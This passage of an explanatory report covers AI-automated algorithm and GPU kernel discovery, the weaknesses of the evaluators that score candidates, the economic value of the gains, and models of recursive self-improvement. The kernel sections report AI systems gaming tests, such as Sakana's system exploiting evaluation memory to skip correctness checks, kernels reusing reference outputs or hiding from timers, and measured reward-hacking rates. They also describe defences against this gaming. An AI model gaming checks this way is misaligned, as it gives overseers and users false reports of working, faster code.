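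A safer approach is to describe the schedule with a few numbers and run every candidate to the end. Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, tuning the warmup length, warmdown length and final learning rate together with 11 other settings. Their test case was a training script that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy had released for agents to improve.

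### Karpathy's autoresearch

Karpathy's autoresearch appeared in March 2026. A coding agent edits one file containing the model and its training program, then trains a small language model for five minutes on one GPU. The agent keeps the change if the model predicts held-out text better, and otherwise restores the old file. The score is in bits per byte, the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of the text, so lower is better. The agent runs about 12 experiments an hour.

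In the best-known run, the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 changes that helped (Fortune, 2026), even though Karpathy had already tuned the code by hand. The agent found these changes on a 12-layer model. Applied together to a 24-layer model, they cut the time needed to match GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, by 11%. *The Dawn of Autonomous ML* reports a drop from 2.02 to 1.80 hours. The larger model was still tiny by commercial standards.

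Garry's List, a news site, describes two other runs, with the agent keeping 15 of 83 changes in one and 29 of 276 in the other. The kept changes included halving the batch size and lengthening the warmdown, both of which adjust existing settings. *How Autoresearch will change Small Language Models adoption* cautions that these early examples are not controlled studies.

### New structure or better settings

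Ferreira and colleagues ran a controlled comparison of nine methods, giving each 24 hours of GPU time, repeated three times, and starting from Karpathy's default score of about 0.991. TPE, a standard tuner that favours settings resembling earlier successes, could change only the 14 numbers and choices, and reached 0.9768 on average. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 could rewrite the whole file, and reached 0.9770. Ordinary tuning could therefore provide almost all of what the agent gained from free access to the code. The best result, 0.9739, came from a hybrid in which Opus 4.6 received a conventional tuner's internal state and could replace some of its proposals.

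Newer agents on the same script did much better than tuning when the goal changed. Chen, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-Research Arena*, set nine goals, such as the smallest model or the shortest training time that still reaches a fixed quality. Each method had up to 100 experiments per goal. These are some of the results with Claude Opus 5:

| Goal | Starting program | TPE | Best agent system |
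|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 50.3 million | 26.4 million | 13.2 million |
| Training time | 600 seconds | 510 seconds | 210 seconds |
| Memory per active request | 33,790 KiB | 17,790 KiB | 1 KiB |

Better language models may explain part of the difference, but the goals matter too. A tuner can shrink a model, but it can't invent a way to reuse the same weights in several layers, as some of the agents did. Even that idea closely parallels recent work by human researchers, as Chen and colleagues point out. Similarly, when Xu and colleagues had a language model trace where the ideas in ASI-Arch's designs came from, the model attributed 52% to published papers, 38% to the system's own earlier experiments, and only 10% to original thinking.

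*Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) analysed 10,469 experiments in which agents built systems to detect collisions in dashcam videos. The choice of architecture explained 94% of the variation in performance, and the settings explained 6%. These shares depend on what the agents tried. If they test some very poor architectures, architecture will explain most of the variation even when the final gains come from tuning a good one. The agents also chose from 108,000 combinations of listed options, so "architecture" here often means picking an existing part.

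Agents have gained less on the NanoGPT speed record. In 2025, Bingchen Zhao and colleagues found that agents struggled to reproduce improvements people had made to the record, even with detailed hints. A year later, Prime Intellect's agents narrowly beat the human record in the optimizer track.

Chen and colleagues also tested whether discoveries from short runs are still useful in longer ones. They used the ideas from all nine searches in a new search that optimized only for quality, then trained the resulting program for an hour instead of ten minutes. It reached 0.9112 bits per byte, compared with 0.9295 for the starting program. The two models were about the same size, so the test covers longer training but not larger models.

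## Why discovery depends on the evaluator

Nearly every search described so far keeps a candidate because of its score. A common argument about automated discovery starts from that fact:

1. A search keeps whatever scores well.
2. If the evaluator makes errors, some candidates score well because of them, and the search keeps these along with the real improvements.
3. The results are therefore only as good as the check.

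The first premise is nearly true by definition, although people sometimes overrule the score. Lu and colleagues, for example, preferred DiscoPOP to five loss functions that had scored higher.

The second premise holds only for errors that favour some candidates over others. A clock that runs 10% slow changes every measured time but not the ranking. The premise also doesn't apply where the check is exact, since a false matrix multiplication scheme can't pass when a computer compares every cell.

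A crude score can guide a search to a good result if some of the high scorers are really good and a better test follows. The result then deserves as much trust as the best independent check it has passed. Lion's developers scored candidate optimizers on tiny models and then rejected those that failed on larger ones. Google chose its Borg scheduling rule in a simulator and then measured it on the live fleet.

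### Four properties of an evaluator

Evaluators differ in how reliably they reject wrong candidates (exactness), how much time or compute they need to score each candidate, how much the score varies by chance (noise), and how well the score reflects the real goal.

| Case | Exactness | Cost per candidate | Noise | Closeness to the goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix schemes | Exact | Tiny | None | Fewer multiplications may not save time |
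| AlphaDev's fixed-length sorts | Exact | Small | None for length, some for timing | Close for short lists |
| Magellan's inlining rule for speed | The compiler allows only legal changes | High: 100 rounds took about a week | High | Close: the running time of a whole compiler |
| Lion | No wrong answers, only poor ones | Up to 20 minutes on one chip | Moderate | Far: the target models were over 10,000 times larger |
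| DiscoPOP | Another language model's grades | High: training a 7-billion-parameter model | Moderate | Uncertain: the best loss in the search did worse than DPO on a new test |

Improving one property often worsens another. Counting instructions, for example, is cheaper and less noisy than timing a program, but further from the goal.

### How a GPU kernel gets its score

GPU kernels written by language models are a hard case because their evaluators have weaknesses in all four respects. The model is usually given code in PyTorch, a widely used library for neural networks, and writes a replacement, often in CUDA, Nvidia's system for programming its GPUs. The evaluator compiles the replacement, runs both versions on the same random inputs, compares the outputs and then times both.

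AlphaDev's developers could test a sorting program on every possible ordering of its inputs, but a kernel may take millions of numbers, so a few random inputs cover almost none of the possibilities. The kernel's outputs also don't have to match the expected ones exactly, because adding the same numbers in a different order changes the rounding. The evaluator therefore accepts small differences, which can let an incorrect kernel pass. For example, a kernel that returns only zeros will pass if every correct output lies between −0.01 and 0.01 and the evaluator tolerates an error of 0.01.

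Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, turned this procedure into a public benchmark. It has 100 tasks with a single operation, 100 with a sequence of operations and 50 with a whole network. The evaluator checks each kernel on five random inputs and times it repeatedly. The benchmark's measure combines correctness and speed:

fastₚ = share of tasks with a correct kernel more than p times as fast as PyTorch

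The fast₀ score is the percentage of tasks for which a model writes a correct kernel, and fast₁ is the percentage for which the kernel is both correct and faster than PyTorch. With one attempt per task, the best fast₁ scores in early 2025 were 12% on single operations, 36% on sequences of operations and 12% on whole networks. Letting a model revise its kernels using error messages and timings raised the best scores to 43%, 72% and 18%.

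### The best of a thousand equal candidates

A search that times many kernels will find an apparent improvement even if there is none. Suppose 1,000 kernels all take exactly one millisecond, and each timing has a normally distributed random error with a standard deviation of 1%. The lowest of the 1,000 timings will be, on average, 3.2 standard deviations below the mean, so that kernel will appear about 3% faster than the others even though it isn't. With a million kernels, the false gain would be about 4.9%.

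Noise can also hide a real improvement. If one of the 1,000 kernels really takes 2% less time than the rest, it records the best time in only about one in eight searches. Timing every kernel ten times and averaging reduces the noise to 0.32% and the false gain to 1%, and the better kernel then has the best average almost every time. Retiming only the selected kernel takes far less time and gives an unbiased figure for it, but doesn't recover a better kernel that the search has already discarded. Neither remedy works fully if the errors persist from one timing to the next, for example because the chip has warmed up and slowed its clock.

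The false gain from noise grows slowly with the number of candidates tested, but a loophole in the evaluator can produce a false speed-up of any size. Repeated timing doesn't remove this false speed-up because the loophole is present in every run.

### Sakana's AI CUDA Engineer

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced a system that evolves CUDA kernels. *The AI CUDA Engineer* (Lange, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) describes how several language models proposed new kernels after seeing up to five earlier ones, ordered from slowest to fastest. The median speedup over PyTorch across all 250 KernelBench tasks was 1.34 times. The company advertised far larger speedups on single operations, including 147 times for one kind of matrix multiplication and 381 times for a normalization step.

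Outsiders could not reproduce the performance gains Sakana AI claimed for its AI CUDA Engineer. Within days Sakana apologized and explained that the system "had found a memory exploit in the evaluation code", which in some cases let it avoid the correctness check. *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (Halfacree, 2025) reports that the company had already discarded some early results because kernels reused the output of an earlier PyTorch run.

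*KernelBench v0.1*, an update from the benchmark's developers at the Scaling Intelligence Lab, describes one such trick. The evaluator runs the PyTorch version first, which leaves the correct answer in the GPU's memory. If the new kernel is then given the same memory for its output, it can pass in almost no time without computing anything. Other kernels on the list call PyTorch's own routines instead of doing the work themselves, or run where the timer doesn't measure them.

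A few such kernels can dominate an average. If 98 kernels are 1.2 times as fast as the baseline and two appear to be 100 times as fast, the average speed-up is 3.2, while the median is still 1.2.

That September, Sakana's researchers published a corrected study, *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization* (Lange, Sun and colleagues, 2025). They ran a newer version of the system on KernelBench's first 200 tasks and measured an average speed-up of 3.13x. The average fell to 1.49x when they left out tasks they considered flawed.

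Many of the flaws were in the tasks rather than the kernels. One task multiplies a matrix by a diagonal matrix, which is zero everywhere off its diagonal. The PyTorch version performs a full matrix multiplication, while the generated kernel simply multiplies each row by one number. The kernel is correct and 51 times as fast, but mostly because the baseline is slow. Another task includes a softmax, which rescales a list of numbers so that they add up to 1. In this task the list has only one entry, so the softmax always returns 1 and the earlier calculations make no difference. A kernel that exploited this gave the right answer 124 times as fast as PyTorch, but nobody needs to solve this problem.

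The corrected figure is also uncertain, because the filter may have removed some useful gains. It removed more than 80 of the 200 tasks, most of them because a language model judged the baseline inefficient.

Lange and colleagues also built a new benchmark with more realistic tasks and several input sizes. The best kernels were up to 2.5 times as fast as PyTorch. Some of these kernels for simple operations lost their advantage on input sizes that the search had not used, but one for a block of an image network kept it.

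### Harder tests and smaller gains

The Scaling Intelligence Lab's update added a check that compares reported times with the hardware's maximum speed. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes about 137 billion operations. An Nvidia H100 can do at most 990 trillion per second in a common 16-bit format, so any reported time below 0.138 milliseconds must be wrong. The update also made many tasks larger, because some had taken only microseconds and the measured time was mostly the fixed overhead of starting a kernel.

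*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) changed both the inputs and the baseline. The standard inputs lie between 0 and 1, and the paper added versions multiplied by 3, 0.01 and −1. The negative inputs exposed a faulty kernel for ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input had the size used in the test, the kernel returned it unchanged, which is correct only if no number is negative, as in the standard inputs. This shortcut gave the kernel an apparent 374-fold speed-up.

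The change to the baseline mattered more, affecting 21% of the tasks on its own, compared with 12% for the new inputs alone. Recent Nvidia GPUs can multiply matrices much faster at slightly lower precision, and PyTorch users can turn this on with one line of code. The original baseline left it off, so a kernel could beat it simply by using the lower precision. Under the old protocol, the kernels from OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the best of seven models, were on average 1.43 times as fast as PyTorch. With the new inputs and baseline, they were 0.88 times as fast.

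The kernels can be useful despite their average of 0.88. GPT-5.5 beat PyTorch on 53% of the tasks, and a user can keep PyTorch's kernel for the rest. In a 16-bit format, where the baseline already uses the fast hardware, GPT-5.5's kernels for sequences of operations were 1.63 times as fast as PyTorch. The models could not revise their code, and stronger ones have appeared since. In *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?*, Agarwal, Garg and Singhal (2026) verified speed-ups on 22 of 56 single operations, with a median of 1.235. They also found that a kernel with an apparent speed-up of 283 had written only 0.3% of its output.

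Longer searches can produce a larger share of false gains, which improve the score on tests visible to the agent but not on tests the researchers held back. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* found false gains in 73.8% of the KernelBench optimizations. Across the whole study, their share grew from 26.4% to 57.8% as the number of optimization steps rose from 10 to 100. The paper classifies all of them as reward hacking, but some may be ordinary overfitting to the visible tasks.

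A kernel that is correct and fast on its own can still fail inside a larger program. *FastKernels* (Oliaro, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested kernels from five agents against those in production software, first alone and then inside complete models. Speed-ups of 1.6 to 6.6 times for individual kernels shrank to at most 1.25 times for complete models, and only 20% of the winning sets of kernels ran correctly without changes. The isolated tests also ranked the agents wrongly. Claude Code matched or beat another agent, KDA, at every level of those tests, but KDA scored three times as high as Claude Code on complete models.

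Oliaro and colleagues set the allowed error by running the production software, recompiling it, running it again, and measuring how much its outputs differed between the two runs. A kernel's output counts as fully correct if its error is no larger than that difference.

The choice of baseline also determines how impressive a search looks. Cao, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *K-Search*, had a language model keep a tree of possible changes to a kernel and estimate how promising each one was. The system works on the most promising change until seven attempts in a row bring no improvement, and then the model revises the tree. This keeps a good idea alive when the first attempt at it has a bug. The researchers tested K-Search on four kernels used to run language models, with 120 evaluations per search. A score of 100 means a kernel as fast as the expert version:

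| Kernel | K-Search | OpenEvolve | ShinkaEvolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention, Qwen3 design | 76.0 | 44.2 | 27.7 |
| Attention, DeepSeek design, reading the prompt | 57.4 | 19.5 | 11.3 |
| Attention, DeepSeek design, writing the reply | 47.1 | 39.9 | 34.7 |
| Mixture of experts | 44.1 | 3.1 | 27.9 |
| Average | 56.1 | 26.7 | 25.4 |

K-Search's average score was 2.1 times OpenEvolve's, but its kernels were only about half as fast as the experts'. Its headline gain of 14.3 times, on the mixture-of-experts kernel, is so large because OpenEvolve scored only 3.1 on that kernel.

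K-Search also beat the best entry in a public contest for a kernel used in protein structure prediction, with a time of 1,030 microseconds against 1,074. The contest had closed, so Cao and colleagues timed their kernel on their own GPUs with the official test program. A difference between machines could account for some or all of the 4% lead.

### Judges and proofs

Large areas of computing have no exact automatic test for candidate solutions. Some researchers are trying to extend AI discovery to these areas with language models that judge candidates, trained models that predict scores, and machine-checked proofs.

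Language-model judges can catch tricks that tests miss. Zhang and colleagues had two models examine the code of 453 kernels that were still faster than PyTorch after the stricter tests. Both models flagged the same six. The researchers found that four of these were real exploits and two were legitimate optimizations. *hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them*, about a benchmark for speeding up real software, reports that up to 30% of a model's attempts passed the tests by gaming them. That figure comes from a language-model detector and includes its mistakes.

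A single judge is less reliable. Lange and colleagues tuned separate judges to spot compilation errors, bad memory access and wrong numerical results. On sets of 30 kernels, half of them faulty, the judges were right 82%, 80% and 73% of the time. That is accurate enough to help decide which kernels to run first. Filtering with the judges raised the share of working kernels in one group of tests from 55–70% to 80–85%. But the judges are not accurate enough for a final check. A judge with 80% accuracy would have wrongly flagged about 90 of the 453 kernels.

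When a judge's verdict is part of the score, the search can also exploit the judge. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) describes a training method that uses GPT-5 as a judge in this way, but only after an ordinary program has checked that the submitted kernel can run. Asking agents to criticize their own work is less dependable. In *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents*, self-criticism reduced false gains on KernelBench by 17 to 19 percentage points in some cases, but it had no consistent benefit on a second benchmark and sometimes made matters worse.

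*Omokage* (2026) uses a verifier that contains no language model and a separate language model that looks for bugs on inputs the tests missed. A program can run any input the model suggests and check whether the kernel fails, so a mistaken suggestion wastes a little time but can't make a faulty kernel pass. By contrast, KernelFalcon relies on tests written by a language model, according to a survey table in *CompoundingKernel* (2026). The table also lists several other systems whose papers mention no protection against cheating.

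Trained predictors also work best as aids to the search. AlphaDev's network predicted running times so that the system rarely had to measure them, and K-Search's language model estimates which changes are worth trying. A bad prediction can waste effort or make either system miss a good candidate, but both systems still judge the final program by real tests and timings.

Proofs offer the strongest check on correctness, as with the Lean-checked results on matrix multiplication. *LARK* (2026) applies Lean to kernels written by language models. The system fixes the theorem for each task before it receives a kernel. An agent then writes the proof, and Lean checks it. If the agent makes a mistake about the kernel, the proof may fail, but Lean won't certify the wrong theorem. However, an agent also writes the formal description of the task, and if that description is wrong, Lean may certify a kernel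 that does the wrong thing. Tests can catch some of these errors.

Proofs are also hard to obtain for many kernels. *LARK* describes an earlier system, ProofWright, that proves memory safety but can show that a kernel matches its reference only when each thread computes one output independently. A proof of correctness does not show how fast a kernel runs, so a proved kernel still needs repeated timings and a fair baseline.

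## How much the discoveries are worth

Reports of discovered algorithms quote four kinds of figure, often without separating them: the number of operations, the running time of one part of a program, the saving for the whole system, and the money or energy saved. A large improvement in one of these can bring almost no improvement in the next. For example, a kernel that passes every test and beats a fair baseline still saves almost no time overall if the program seldom runs it.

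### From operations to money

| Discovery | Operations | One part | Whole system |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's bound on matrix multiplication | Exponent down from 2.371 to 2.25 | No gain at any usable size | None |
| AlphaDev's five-element sort | 43 instructions instead of 46 | 61% to 74% less time | Long lists: between 2.8% less time and 1.2% more |
| AlphaEvolve's tile sizes | No change | Kernel 23% faster | Gemini's training takes 1% less time |
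| Google's cooling system in 2016 | Not applicable | 40% less energy for cooling | About 1.6% less for a typical efficient building |

An instruction count can also understate an improvement. AlphaDev reduced the count by only three, and most of the time it saved on short lists probably came from removing jumps, which the count doesn't include.

A count may also cover only some of the operations. For two 4 by 4 matrices of ordinary numbers, the textbook method takes 64 multiplications and 48 additions, or 112 operations. The best published version of the scheme with 48 multiplications needs 204 other operations, for a total of 252. Dumas and colleagues counted 1,216 operations besides the multiplications in a program written directly from the scheme's coefficients, before their software found sums that the program could reuse.

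Vitalik Buterin thinks most of the recent AI-discovered algorithms are galactic. Galactic algorithms improve greatly on the first measure but not at all on the other three.

Few announcements give the value of a discovery in money. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2026 that FM Logistic's routes improved by 10.4%, which saves 15,000 km a year. If staff walk those routes at 5 km an hour, that is 3,000 hours a year, or less than two full-time jobs. Google's scheduling rule recovers only 0.7% of computing resources, but in a fleet of a million machines that would equal 7,000 machines. The May 2026 announcement also says that AlphaEvolve improved a neural network that plans how much electricity each power station should supply. The network now finds a workable plan in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. This reduces the need for expensive further processing, but the announcement doesn't give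 the saving in money or electricity.

### How good the old method was

When outsiders repeated the measurements, the gains often shrank. VeLO missed training targets that Adam reached, Lion's lead on language models disappeared once researchers tuned AdamW equally well, and GPT-5.5's kernels were slower than PyTorch on average under a stricter protocol. Nobody outside Google can repeat the measurement of its scheduling rule.

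Mathematical records are easier to check, but a record may be weak because nobody has recently tried to beat it. Berthold, Kamp and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-the-Box Global Optimization for Packing Problems*, tested this on the kind of packing problem for which AlphaEvolve had set records. They wrote each problem as a list of equations and inequalities and gave it to two general-purpose optimizers. A typical run took up to about four hours on one processor core. The optimizers found many new best packings. The group had already improved some of AlphaEvolve's results shortly after those results were released.

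Two of the five researchers work for the company that sells one of the optimizers, but the team published its models and solutions, so others can check the packings. The method also needs people to formulate some of the problems. Textbook definitions are enough for packing circles into a square, but packing them into an ellipse required a new formulation, which the researchers regard as their main contribution to modelling.

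Improvements on such problems have become tiny. For 26 circles in a square, AlphaEvolve reached a total radius of 2.63586. *FrugalEvo* (2026) reports 2.635996, about 0.005% more, for $1.68. The search included enlarging the circles slightly, within the error that the evaluator tolerated. Berthold and colleagues rejected any solution that broke a constraint by any amount in standard computer arithmetic, because some of their improvements were about as small as an optimizer's usual tolerance.

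Simpler methods don't always match AlphaEvolve's results. *CodeEvolve* (2025) compared its full evolutionary method with a naive version and with no evolution at all. When packing 32 circles, only the full method beat AlphaEvolve's score. With 26 circles, the naive version also beat it but needed more than twice as many evaluations as the full method. *EvoX* (2026) matched or beat AlphaEvolve on five of seven mathematical tasks within 100 rounds, but couldn't compare how much computation the two systems used because Google has not published AlphaEvolve's number of rounds.

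### Davis's assessment and the missing failures

Davis gave AlphaEvolve a mixed assessment in June 2025. Davis saw the range of its successes as a strong point in its favour. It had improved 13 mathematical results, several matrix schemes and a few of Google's own programs, whereas FunSearch had solved only four problems when DeepMind announced it. By Davis's account, DeepMind had conceded that AlphaTensor was a dead end because it could not extend the system beyond matrix multiplication. Davis called AlphaEvolve's practical gains impressive but thought Google had given too little information for anyone to judge them properly.

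The mathematics seemed less important to Davis. In 11 dimensions, for example, nobody can fit more than 868 spheres around a central one, so going from 592 to 593 closed only 0.36% of the gap to that limit. One of the human papers that reached 592 did so in one paragraph of a general study of symmetry, and Davis thought that study more likely to lead to further results. Davis also objected to the complex numbers in the 48-multiplication scheme, but Dumas and colleagues removed them the same month.

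Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve improved a program for correcting DNA sequencing errors, which reduced mistakes in detecting genetic variants by 30%. It also proposed circuits for Google's quantum processor with a tenth of the error of earlier ones. Davis had seen no evidence that AlphaEvolve would help any science outside mathematics, and these later results provide some. But both tasks have a numerical score, so they are consistent with Davis's other complaint, that the range of suitable problems is "remarkably narrow".

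Google has since disclosed some of what Davis requested about the failures, human hours and computing behind its results, but only for mathematics. The first AlphaEvolve paper reported only that the system matched or beat the best known result on about 75% of more than 50 problems, and beat it on about 20%. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* covers 67 problems, including those the researchers tried only briefly and those on which AlphaEvolve fell short. The summary in *Researchers tested Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve AI coding agent on 67 mathematical problems*, posted with Wagner, puts the number of improved solutions at about 20.

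Preparing a problem took up to a few hours on average. That figure doesn't account for the user's expertise, and specialists in a problem always got much better results than other users. On one fairly easy inequality, many runs with a cheap language model beat the published bound for a few dollars. The cheap model needed about twice as many calls as the expensive one, but its output cost about a thirtieth as much. On a harder problem, the cheap model failed to find the best constructions. The paper doesn't list the computing used for each of the 67 problems.

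Google has published only successes for its infrastructure. The May 2026 announcement lists no failures or computing costs, and Google's figures for human time are imprecise. Google DeepMind (2025) says AlphaEvolve replaced "weeks of expert effort" on kernels with days of automated experiments, while the technical paper compares days with months.

The success rate matters because the savings from successful searches have to cover the cost of the failed ones. Suppose a search costs $10,000 and each success saves $100,000. If one search in five succeeds, each success costs $50,000 and the method saves money. If only one in twenty succeeds, each success costs $200,000 and the method loses money.

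According to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *AI生成手稿宣称破解矩阵乘法指数极限，OpenAI称结论仍待复核* (2026), OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 research questions and has released 730 manuscripts in 375 series. The selected results averaged about three hours of ChatGPT Pro computing each. If each series answers one question, about 9% of the questions led to a release. If the other questions took equally long, OpenAI used about 32 hours of computing per series.

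### How soon people caught up

An improvement that saves $1 million a year is worth only about $83,000 if engineers would have found it a month later anyway. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the AI result, but the time people took to match or improve it gives a clue:

| AI result | What people did next | Lag | Starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaTensor: 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2, 47 multiplications | Kauers and Moosbauer found another scheme with 47 | Days | The textbook method |
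| AlphaTensor: 5 by 5 matrices modulo 2, 96 multiplications | Kauers and Moosbauer reached 95 | Days | AlphaTensor's scheme |
| AlphaDev: sorting three elements, 17 instructions | Neri wrote programs with 14 and 15 | Under two months | AlphaDev's claim that 17 was the minimum |
| AlphaEvolve: 4 by 4 matrices, 48 complex multiplications | Dumas and colleagues removed the complex numbers | About a month | AlphaEvolve's scheme |
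| OpenAI: exponent of 9/4 | Shpilka gave an explicit algorithm | 25 days | OpenAI's proof |
| OpenAI: exponent of 9/4 | Pass gave a self-contained construction | Four weeks | OpenAI's proof, studied with Codex |

One reading is that the problems were neglected and not very hard. The first row fits this reading well. For 4 by 4 matrices modulo 2, Strassen's count of 49 multiplications had stood for 53 years, yet a random walk from the textbook method reached 47 on an ordinary computer. Kaporin had also announced a scheme with 48 multiplications six months before AlphaEvolve did. The AlphaEvolve researchers similarly say of their mathematical results that the system excels at constructions "already within reach of current mathematics" that nobody had taken the time to find.

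Gideoni and colleagues provide further support. One of their simple methods matched or beat AlphaEvolve on four of nine problems, with a budget of $20 per problem. The language model they used was trained on data only up to January 2025, before Google announced AlphaEvolve, so it could not have memorized the answers. But the researchers took the problems from the AlphaEvolve paper, and a large part of the work is finding problems that a search can solve.

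The other reading is that people learned from the AI results where to look. Four of the six human results in the table start from the AI's scheme or proof. Kauers and Moosbauer, for example, reached 95 multiplications by starting from the AI's scheme, and could not get there from the textbook method.

In one experiment in *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale*, a small hint greatly improved AlphaEvolve's search for small Nikodym sets. These are sets of points in a finite grid such that every point of the grid lies on a line whose other points all belong to the set. Without the hint, AlphaEvolve found only sets much larger than the best known. When the researchers told it what size was possible, but not how to achieve it, it immediately found much smaller sets and eventually came close to that size. People may also benefit from learning that a better answer exists.

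AlphaEvolve then proposed a promising construction for the same problem in three dimensions, built from complicated surfaces. Terence Tao, one of the researchers, simplified it by hand, added ideas from probability and obtained a set that beat the previous record.

Specialists had worked on the exponent of matrix multiplication for decades with little progress before OpenAI's proofs, so the problem had not been neglected. They understood the new argument well enough to simplify it within weeks, but following a proof is much easier than finding one. A short lag therefore suggests neglect for a small matrix scheme, which few people had pursued with modern search, but not for a famous open problem.

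Duraisamy (2025), in *Math breakthroughs, AI systems & the value of feedback*, rejects both the idea that AlphaEvolve did mathematics beyond human ability and the idea that it was "just searching". Duraisamy expects such systems to speed up discovery where the scoring is trustworthy.

Sometimes AI overtakes recent human work. People had reached 592 spheres in 11 dimensions in papers published in 2024 and 2025, and AlphaEvolve found 593 in May 2025. Prime Intellect's agents beat a training record that people were still competing to improve. Zadeh's record for the laser method appeared on 6 October 2026, four days after OpenAI released its bound of 9/4. A lead of a few weeks or months is worth less than solving a problem that would have stayed open for decades, but it is hard to explain these results by saying that people had neglected the problems.

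### What stayed in use

How much a discovery saves also depends on how long it is used. Google's scheduling rule had run for more than a year when the company announced it in May 2025. A year later, Novikov and colleagues called AlphaEvolve a core part of Google's infrastructure, but they did not say whether the rule and the kernels from the first announcement were still in use.

Some older discoveries have been in use for years. Google has used neural networks in its compiler since around 2020, and language models such as PaLM and Llama use Swish, a one-line formula found by an automated search in 2017. Anyone can copy Swish, while the compiler networks need training software and people to maintain it. But Swish's long use is weaker evidence for automated search than it seems, because the search rediscovered an idea that people had already had.

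## Whether the gains compound

AlphaEvolve uses Gemini models to write candidate programs, and one of its discoveries cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Some researchers expect feedback loops like this one to compound and speed up AI progress as a whole. They argue that discovered improvements make AI cheaper or better, that developers put the savings into more search, that better models search more effectively, and that new improvements don't become hard to find too quickly.

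Any series of improvements compounds in the weak sense that the gains multiply. The argument depends on a stronger claim, that each gain makes the next one come sooner.

### Twenty rounds of 1%

If a search finds twenty successive 1% speedups to training, training becomes 1.01²⁰ ≈ 1.22 times as fast, a gain of 22%. Adding the speedups would give 20%, so compounding contributes only two percentage points.

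Now suppose each round yields half as much as the one before:

1.01 × 1.005 × 1.0025 × …

The total gain never exceeds about 2%, no matter how many rounds follow, and nearly all of it comes in the first five. Many searches on a single problem look more like this second case. In Sander's circle-packing search, the first five rounds produced most of the improvement over the starting program. Developers can start a new series of gains by moving to a new problem, but if they begin with the slowest part of a program, each later target tends to add less to the overall gain.

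### What a small saving buys

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a year of progress equals about 110 separate gains of 1%, so each is worth about three days. The 11% that Karpathy's autoresearch saved would be worth a little over five weeks, if it carried over to the largest models.

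How much a saving helps the next search depends on how the developer uses the freed computing. Suppose a laboratory uses 90% of its computing for training and 10% for search. Cutting the computing needed for training by 1% frees 0.9% of the total, which would increase the computing for search by 9% if all of it went there. If the laboratory trains a slightly larger model instead, the amount for search doesn't change. Outsiders can't check which happens. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists detailed figures on experimental computing among the data that laboratories could usefully publish.

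Purchases matter far more than savings. Alphabet, Google's parent company, plans to spend nearly $205 billion on infrastructure in 2026, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). A 1% saving on that spending would be worth about $2 billion.

Using the saving to train a better model helps even less at first. In the illustrative loss curves used earlier to compare two designs, part of the loss shrinks as C^(−0.15), so 1% more computing lowers that part by 0.15%. The effect on a search is very likely too small to detect.

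Larger jumps between models do help AlphaEvolve. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, presents evidence that public models are quickly getting better at the skills AI research needs. But this progress may not come from optimizations discovered by AI. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which learn to work through a problem before answering. Benchmark scores may also exaggerate the improvement. Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress* points out that laboratories train models to do well on popular benchmarks, so models may not be improving as quickly at other tasks.

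### The condition for accelerating growth

Economists use a simple model to work out whether such a loop speeds up:

A′/A = R^λ × A^(−β)

Here A is the efficiency of AI software, A′/A is its growth rate, and R is research effort. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort helps. With λ = 1, doubling the effort doubles the growth rate, and with λ = 0.5 it raises the rate by 41%. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. With β = 1, the same effort produces half the growth rate once efficiency has doubled.

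Suppose AI systems do all the research on a fixed number of chips. When software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of these systems, so R rises in proportion to A. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ−β), which increases over time only if λ/β exceeds 1. If the ratio is below 1, efficiency keeps growing, but at a slowing rate.

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) derives this condition and cites estimates of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, a ratio of 1.39. It takes 4.5 months as the length of the first doubling, based on the recent pace of improvement in training efficiency. Keeping λ at 1.40 and changing β gives these times for a 32-fold gain, or five doublings:

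| Ratio λ/β | Each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for five doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.39 | 24% shorter | 14 months |
| 1.07 | 6% shorter | 20 months |
| 1.00 | The same length | 22.5 months |
| 0.80 | 27% longer | 39 months |

With a ratio of 1.39, the doubling times shrink so fast that efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 19 months. That is impossible, so the model must fail before then.

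The ratio of λ to β determines whether growth accelerates, and the difference between them determines how sharply. *GATE* (2025), a model of how AI automation affects the economy, uses a λ of 0.4 and a ratio of 1.25, which gives a β of 0.32. Each doubling would then take about 5% less time than the last. With the same ratio and a λ of 1.40, it would take 18% less.

This assumes that AI does all the research, whereas today's automated searches do a small part of it. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) models research labour as the sum of human and AI researchers, with only the number of AI researchers growing with A. If AI provides a share s of the labour, a 1% rise in efficiency raises total labour by only s%. With the number of human researchers fixed, growth accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 1/s. The ratio would have to exceed 20 if AI's share were 5%, and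 2 if it were 50%. A loop that runs only through discovered kernels and optimizers is therefore very unlikely to accelerate by itself, though the condition becomes easier to meet as AI does more of the research.

### Estimates close to the threshold

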